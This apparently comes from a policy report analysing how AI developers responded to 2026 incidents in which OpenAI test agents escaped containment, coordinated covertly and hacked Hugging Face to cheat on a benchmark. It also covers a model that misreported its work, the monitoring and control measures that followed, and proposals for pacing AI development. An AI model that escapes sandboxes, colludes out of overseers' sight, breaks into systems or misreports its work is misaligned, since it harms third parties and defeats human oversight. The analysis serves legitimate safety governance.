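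Barkett and colleagues propose that companies let safety staff delay a release without the consent of managers under pressure to ship. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and an outside body would publish its own investigations, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* also suggests preparing the public, perhaps with realistic fiction. The film *The China Syndrome* may have made people more afraid during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but nobody can tell how much of the reaction was due to the film.

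Most of these preparations would help governments respond quickly and establish what happened. They would do less to make developers accept a large alignment tax, because a draft treaty can require expensive oversight only if somebody has worked out which methods to require and what they cost. Developers could test such methods at full scale on one model now and publish the costs. If a government already had those results when an accident happened, it could demand more than reports and a short delay.

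## What AI companies gave up after the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked another company. The attack injured nobody and its cause soon became clear, as at Three Mile Island, but no regulator had authority over every frontier developer. Any sacrifices made in response had to come from the companies themselves, at least at first. The following months therefore give some idea of how much an accident can change companies' behavior when no regulator can force them to change.

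### The July attack and the September escape

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. In May and June, OpenAI was training an experimental model it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents running on this model found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although the company had allowed neither. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know its significance, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests.

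The agents soon had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that couldn't find an answer broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, to look for one. Some agents refused to take part, and the rest gained nothing because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

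Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, writes that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports about 1,200 agents on the message board, but only for 7 to 13 July.

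The September escape was much smaller. On 20 September, an OpenAI model working on an information-search task reached the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access, and sent questions to a public chatbot. This happened a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls.

### What OpenAI did and what it cost

OpenAI described most of its early measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Several concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens behaviour that scores well.

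| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cost, where known |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this case by case | Research delays of unknown length |
| Late July to early August | Paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| 7 August | Restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model that might have critical hacking ability | Slower testing, with much of the work still on hold on 18 August |
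| 18 August | Announced stronger isolation and wider monitoring, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and shifted resources to safety | About 20% extra computing for the work it monitors |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training its most capable models again | Up to 11 days |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A new top model 17 to 47 days later than planned |
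| 1 October | Resumed training without internet access | Large-scale attack tests by AI agents, at an unknown price |

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the second pause as 11 days, which would mean it began on the day of the escape. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and if it began then, it lasted six days. An OpenAI manager wrote at about that time that the most capable models "remained" stopped, which favours the longer figure. Some newspapers date the cancellation of the release to 29 September, but OpenAI confirmed it on the evening of 28 September, US time.

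Both of OpenAI's pauses were partial. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the first. Together, the pauses lasted at most 25 days, or 27% of a three-month lead. OpenAI probably lost less ground than that, for the same reason that Anthropic's six-week delay probably set it back much less than six weeks. However, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, well after the first pause ended, so the pauses alone don't account for the whole delay.

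The only dollar estimate is for the investigation. Experts told Fortune in early August that its computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI says its new security standards came at "great cost" but has given no total.

It isn't clear how much of this the July attack caused. OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. Its Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development at that threshold, so the slowdown was partly the company keeping an earlier promise. The slowdown was short. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* puts the release of GPT-6 Astra at 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the finding.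 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework.

In its August account of the attack, OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. The accident and the Astra finding came within three weeks of each other, and nobody outside the company can say what either would have led to on its own.

### The cancelled model

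*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model could finish harder tasks without help than its predecessors could, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

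*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) said OpenAI would not release the model at all. AFP seems to have been right. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names the September model, GPT-6 Astra, as its predecessor, so OpenAI had skipped a version.

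Customers got a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so they waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. OpenAI still had two cheaper models to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which followed the September release (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers complained that it got into unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks, and OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

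A few weeks without a new flagship model can matter in this market. On the day of the announcement, software developer Reece (2026) noted in a blog post, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, that people were already leaving for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 because of its price and quality. Reece also suspects that OpenAI arranged the news to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day.

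There was also a commercial argument for cancelling, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product. Safety and usefulness therefore partly coincided. The stricter hacking safeguards on GPT-6.2 look more like a pure sacrifice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may hinder some legitimate security research, which is a performance tax on the customers who do that work.

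### How much of the spending was oversight

OpenAI divides its safeguards into security, monitoring and alignment. The technical report on the July attack adds a fourth heading, incident response, which covers, for example, who may stop a training run.

Security seems to have taken most of the engineering effort. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly, limits connections between its internal systems, and continually has its own models attack the barriers. Before resuming training in October, it built what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". These measures limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but they don't count as oversight because they don't help anyone judge whether the model's work is honest or correct. OpenAI would also need many of them to keep out human hackers.

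Monitoring counts toward the alignment tax. Since August, OpenAI has required it for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by Astra. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and are supposed to stop the work if they can't.

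Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, though OpenAI says this varies a lot between kinds of work. By Leike's measure this is a 20% tax, and a team on a fixed budget would get about a sixth less work done. The rate is twice what Leike thought might be prohibitive in a product for customers, but the tax falls mostly on internal training and testing, where it slows research and customers don't notice it directly.

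The figure is smaller as a share of everything OpenAI spends on computing. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its computing the monitored work used, but monitoring would add a little under 7% to the total if that share were a third, and 2% if it were a tenth. Both results are in the same range as the few per cent that developers were probably already spending on oversight, and well below the 35% for having experts check a tenth of training answers in the earlier example.

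OpenAI had much of this monitoring before July, but it did not run it on the tests from which the agents escaped. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI had left the monitoring off some work because it considered that work less risky, not because competition made monitoring impractical, and an accident was enough to make the company extend it.

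The new monitoring is also limited as oversight. It is designed to detect misconduct such as data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. It wouldn't show whether a long proof or an experimental result was right, which is the harder problem that debate and recursive reward modelling address. It also relies partly on written reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

The alignment work during training comes closer to addressing that harder problem. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. A model can now earn a reward for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping. Models are also trained to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Building and checking the graders could become very expensive for long tasks, and OpenAI has not published the cost. It has said that it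 moved staff to "security, safety, and alignment", but not how many people or how it divided them.

When OpenAI moved research into its new, safer environments, it also made a smaller decision to give safety and alignment work priority over the experiments that usually compete with it for chips.

### What the rivals did

In response to OpenAI's accident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 30 July it reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. It then paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused both companies of paying lip service to global rules while continuing development.

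The review was useful because without it, three organisations might never have learned that Claude was responsible. The pause is harder to call a sacrifice, because stopping outside tests slows development only if the company holds back its models until the tests resume. During the pause, the company also learns less about what those models can do.

Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. The company blamed a configuration mistake by an independent testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google and xAI don't appear to have announced a pause or a review in response to the July attack.

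| Company | Known response in July and August 2026 | Did it pause training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investigation, stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | Yes, in part |
| Anthropic | Review of 141,000 test runs, pause in outside hacking tests | Not that it announced |
| Meta | Disclosure of its own incident | Not that it announced |
| Google and xAI | None that they announced | Not that they announced |

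OpenAI's rivals had some reason to do less. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, somebody had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that Anthropic saw no sign of its models trying to cheat. A company can easily correct a wrong setting and convince itself that the setting was the whole problem.

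METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has listed 44 cases, involving more than one major developer, in which agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A developer that treats the July attack as OpenAI's failure alone is therefore making the mistake that Tan's model describes, in which each company believes its own AI is the safer one.

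Employees at rival companies went further than their employers. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 people at frontier developers signed a letter asking for the means to slow automated AI development. Anthropic made larger sacrifices in November, when it delayed its next training run and paused general releases. By then four months had passed and many other things had happened, so it's hard to attribute much of this to the July attack.

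### Did OpenAI do enough?

The September escape is the most obvious evidence that OpenAI's new controls were not enough. A model got past them 33 days after OpenAI announced them, and the company admitted to a gap in its network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch also failed. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

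In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, said that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

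These October findings are weaker evidence against the August measures than they may seem. The pilot review took place earlier in the year, so it may have examined the old system. As for the warnings to other organisations, OpenAI had reported no incident later than 20 July until it disclosed the September escape, so most of the known damage came before the new controls. That damage shows how long the company had failed to notice what its agents were doing, which is a serious failing but a separate question from whether the August measures worked.

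Critics also thought OpenAI had kept too much control over the investigation. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they had six days on OpenAI's premises. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for independence on such restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access that air crash investigators get.

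The more fundamental complaint is that OpenAI was fixing the wrong thing. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary also on LessWrong, argues that the company understands it has a problem but thinks it is mostly a prosaic one. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise said that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An agent trying to cheat on a test will keep looking for another way out, and by September an agent had found one. OpenAI would partly agree, since it also changed how it trains its models, but retraining takes longer to show results than a new barrier does.

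OpenAI's defenders can point out that it had never before paused any part of its development over safety. No law forced it to stop, and its American rivals were at most a few months behind. Sam Altman wrote in August that OpenAI believed "the entire field will have to coordinate" but would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for about a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October, if we count the longer figure for the second pause.

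OpenAI's faster reaction is more impressive. In May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but training continued for almost two months. In September, OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models after one model asked a chatbot some questions. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI could have restarted sooner with a less thorough search.

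OpenAI gave up far more than it had given up before July, mostly time and engineering effort spent on containment. That is a reasonable response to agents breaking out, but it doesn't show whether the company would give up as much for oversight that permanently slowed every training run.

### What one company's reaction can show

OpenAI voluntarily stopped twice in one summer and then threw away a finished model, so competition does not make it impossible for a frontier developer to stop. A developer with close rivals can evidently give up several weeks.

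It is much harder to predict the industry's behavior from this. OpenAI had caused the accident, so it faced angry victims and politicians as well as new evidence about the danger. Within weeks, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also had broken systems to repair, which alone would have forced it to stop some of its work. Its rivals received nearly the same evidence without most of the blame or the repairs, and they gave up much less. This suggests that blame and necessity influenced OpenAI more than the evidence did. The comparison is rough, because the rivals' own incidents were milder and they may have made unannounced changes.

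The size of the accident matters too. Nobody died, and Hugging Face lost only limited private data. A worse accident might have pushed the other companies to act, or it might have led them to argue that they needed better AI for defence. One of the outside investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last, in which case developers may not get a better chance to learn from an accident they can survive.

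OpenAI's conditions for restarting also limit what anyone can infer from its pauses. After the September escape, it said it would resume training once it had closed the gap and attacked the repaired system without success. Engineers could meet that condition in days. A condition such as "when we can reliably check the work of models this capable" might have kept training stopped for months or years, and no company has yet accepted one. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. If it also ends those pauses as soon as it repairs the barriers, they will slow its schedule without adding much oversight.

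## When companies agree to slow down together

When OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, its rivals kept going, so it lost time and fell behind them. If every frontier developer had stopped for the same weeks, they would all have finished later but in the same order. This makes a shared delay easier to accept than a lone one. Although each company still sells an older model for longer than it would like and may fall behind developers outside the agreement, it doesn't fall behind the others in it.

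In the earlier example, a company with a three-month lead fell 12 weeks behind its rival because it alone delayed by 25 weeks. If the rival accepts the same delay, the company keeps its lead.

Each company has to believe that the others will comply, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, at some levels of risk two firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. To support that belief, companies need a limit defined the same way for all of them, a way for outsiders to check compliance, and a penalty for breaking the limit. They also need legal permission, because competition law restricts deals in which rivals agree to offer their customers less.

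Better checks allow smaller penalties. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company could earn an extra $2 billion by secretly ignoring the limit, and would keep the money even if caught. If the checks catch half of all violations, any penalty above $4 billion makes cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion. If no court can impose a fine, companies can threaten to abandon the limit themselves, but Han, Pereira and colleagues found that this kind of retaliation fails when the prize could be won soon, since the cheat may win before the others can react.

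### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) quotes its request that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) counts over 1,100 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and several chief scientists and co-founders. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and their request did not commit any company to a limit.

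On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more definite plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and warned that parts of the second would be "legally challenging" without government support. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so, rather than that companies would halt training.

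Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment on evaluators. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. The two companies that had committed to evaluators still had no common limit for them to check.

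President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

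1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

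All four layers concern the quality of a company's controls. None limits how fast it may develop AI, so a company could pass every audit while going as fast as it can. The accord also sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text contains only a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord may still improve matters at the companies that had done least. Google and xAI had announced no review after OpenAI's July incident, and both have now accepted outside auditors in principle.

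Congress could have added the missing penalty, but one attempt to do so failed the same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Lau and colleagues count two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked this way in September. One objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone, but no such vote was expected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" and no legislation.

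### The problem with competition law

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" gives subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

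If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company can legally slow down alone, which would hurt its business most, but companies cannot legally agree to slow down together, which their businesses could withstand. However, the plaintiffs' evidence looks weak. They rely largely on public statements made on a single day. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific in theirs, and the definite commitment that Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow any company down. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but its signers were asking a government to act.

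Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from holding the talks an agreement would need, such as talks about when each plans its next training run. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them. The White House accord does a little to enable them, because the companies agreed in it to meet regularly and establish standards. Trump's signature may make federal prosecutors less likely to object to those meetings, but private plaintiffs can still sue under American competition law without the government's consent.

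Companies can avoid the problem by copying one another without agreeing to anything. Amodei says he encourages this by asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. The method also works better for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival loses almost nothing by admitting evaluators to please recruits, but to delay a model by half a year, it needs to know that others will do the same.

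A law would avoid the problem altogether, since companies that obey the same statute haven't made a deal with each other.

### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic had taken on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the date moved from November to January 2027, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company also moved staff to safety work, stopped general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

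No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, since OpenAI had broken systems to repair. But Anthropic decides for itself when its progress is good enough, and nothing obliges its rivals to wait with it.

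Amodei presents these measures as first steps towards rules that he would like to see in law. His outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
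- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to build the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

The first three would mostly tell the public and the government what companies are doing. The last two, which Amodei's critics focus on, would slow companies down.

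### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who visits for a few days sees what the company chooses to show. METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI after the July incident. Under Amodei's plan, a team from an organisation such as METR would instead be embedded in the company. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Assessing the training process matters because a company can make a model less honest during training in ways that tests of the finished model may miss.

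Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But unlike a bank, whose supervisors are there by law, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away. Access alone also does not prevent a disaster, since examiners were already working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 crisis.

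Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Hosting them requires a company to give up some secrecy and staff time, which is little next to a frontier training budget. A company that wants to accept a large alignment tax benefits indirectly, because if its rivals have evaluators too, it can find out whether those rivals are accepting one as well.

### Waiting periods

AI companies already use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Under a waiting period, they could not do this for a set time after a new model is ready, so researchers would have to keep using the older one. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency extend the period substantially. In August, Lifland and colleagues had proposed a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They add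 that a wait would also delay when a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research and shape its successor to serve its own aims.

A waiting period delays a company's research by less time than the wait lasts. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster (an invented figure). During a 14-day wait, the company does 14 days of work with its old model that it could have finished in just under 12 with the new one, so it loses a little over two days. In a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days in the shorter wait and 45 in the longer one. The losses add up over successive models, and they grow as AI does more of the work.

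A waiting period also has little effect on the company's income. Amodei's wording applies the rule only to making future models more capable, so the company could sell the new model in the meantime or use it for safety research. That makes the wait one of the easier sacrifices for companies with impatient investors to accept.

Amodei's rule would be harder to enforce because it covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could improve a model in many small steps, none of them significant on its own. Evaluators would also have to decide which uses of a new model count as capabilities research.

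### Counting computing power and capping it

Larsen and Dean's proposal for verified disclosure, introduced above, tries to solve the enforcement problem by having a company log every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

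Larsen and Dean argue that almost any agreement to slow down needs a way to verify how companies use their chips. Otherwise, a company can get around a limit on training, or a costly safeguard, by ignoring it on some of its chips and hiding or misreporting what those chips are doing. They admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains on chips it has labelled for other uses. That condition is hard to meet, and an auditor would probably spend most of their effort checking it.

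Once outsiders can check how companies use their computing power, companies or a government can limit it. Larsen and Dean suggest that from January 2027 capabilities research should get no more than 15%. In their hypothetical sample it starts at 64%, so the company would have to cut it by more than three quarters. They also show what a slightly milder cut could look like:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
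|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company has nearly three times as much computing power for safety research and for customers. If customers buy the extra capacity, the company recovers some of what it gives up. It may have to lower its prices to sell that capacity, particularly if its rivals are also selling more.

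A cap set as a share of computing power allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power triples every year (the hypothetical rate used earlier for OpenAI's pledge), 15% of it will equal 64% of the original amount after about 16 months. The capped share would have to shrink over time to keep research at the lower level.

Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested minimums instead, perhaps 70% of computing for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company that used that share to improve capabilities would be giving the improvements to its rivals. They also proposed a simple emergency measure, a temporary halt in which companies have to spend all their computing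 on serving customers. They think the US government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

### How much delay each measure would bring

Larsen, Dean, and Lifland and colleagues all work with the AI Futures Project, which has estimated how much several of these measures would delay certain milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* equals the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. A later milestone is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The *intelligence explosion* is the very rapid progress the group expects once AI systems improve AI.

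| Measure | Main assumption | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | In force throughout the acceleration | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | In force throughout the acceleration | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
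| 60- to 90-day waiting period | From January 2027, for every small improvement | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | From January 2027, for every small improvement | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | From January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for the first two measures and the longer waiting period are medians. Lifland describes those for the longer waiting period as highly uncertain and their main assumption as generous, because a real rule would probably miss some small improvements. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate, and it concerns a different milestone, so the figures don't show that the cap is exactly six times as effective as the longer wait. The group also campaigns for a much longer slowdown than any of these measures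 would bring, so estimates from researchers who don't would be useful.

The ranking is still plausible. When one run is postponed, researchers can use the delay to prepare it better. A waiting period takes away their best tool for a while after each improvement, and the cap takes away most of their computing power every day. Anthropic's 14-day wait attracted less attention than its six-week delay, but it should have several times the effect if the company maintains it.

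Larsen and Dean don't think even a year is enough. They would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place, and they expect an AI takeover to remain a serious danger without one.

### Capping computing or requiring proof of safety

Amodei would rather require a company whose model reached a dangerous level of capability to show that its safety and security had improved to match. If it couldn't, the government could stop it from training or deploying the model. Engineers call the document that makes such an argument a safety case. This rule has the advantage of addressing the danger directly, since a company could go ahead only if its safety case was convincing, however much computing it had used.

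This kind of rule can also reward a company for accepting a large alignment tax. Lifland and colleagues give the example of limiting each company to a 1% risk per month of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to adopt AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, since these would lower their assessed risk. By Leike's measure, that is a tax of 900%. A cap on research computing could have the opposite effect. A company that can use only 15% of its chips for capabilities research will want to get as much as possible from each one, which makes it harder to adopt a safer design that needs ten times the computing.

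Nobody knows how to measure the risk. A limit of 1% a month allows about 11% a year, and an assessor who mistakes 3% a month for 1% would allow about 31% a year. Lifland thinks arguments over whether to block a particular model are unavoidable given the present state of the science. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep such decisions from becoming arbitrary or secretive, which would help with favouritism but wouldn't make the risk measurable. Companies would write the safety cases, and they know far more about their models than any official does. A malicious or incompetent government could also misuse its discretion. Counting chip-hours is an easier job for an auditor, even with some disputes over what the chips were doing.

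The disagreement is mostly about timing. In August the AI Futures Project called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but said it needs more preparation. It now objects to relying on safety cases "right now". Lifland also thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, since trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves would be worse.

A cap looks like the better first agreement for companies that distrust one another, because rivals can verify it without agreeing on how dangerous their models are. But a company can obey the cap and spend nothing extra on alignment, so if the aim is to make companies pay for expensive oversight, they would later have to provide some proof of safety.

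### Who should set the pace

Many critics think companies shouldn't be making these decisions. The AI Daily Brief lists complaints about the July letter. Some people saw it as virtue signalling or as naive about China. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, or asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the subscribers' lawsuit, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

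It is reasonable to suspect companies of self-interest when they agree to slow down together. A slowdown that preserves their current ranking benefits the leader. A cap set as a share of each company's computing power also favours the largest companies, because one with four times as many chips as its rival could use four times as many for research under the cap. Companies negotiating in private would have little reason to correct either bias, and the public, which bears much of the risk, would have no say.

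The companies answer the demand that they simply stop by pointing to the competitive pressure described in the July letter. Amodei can reply to the charge that they are writing their own rules by saying that he is asking for a law. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness. An industry trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz criticises much else in Amodei's November essay but strongly agrees with him on both. However, Amodei rules out a pause, so he assumes in his proposals that Anthropic will keep building more capable models.

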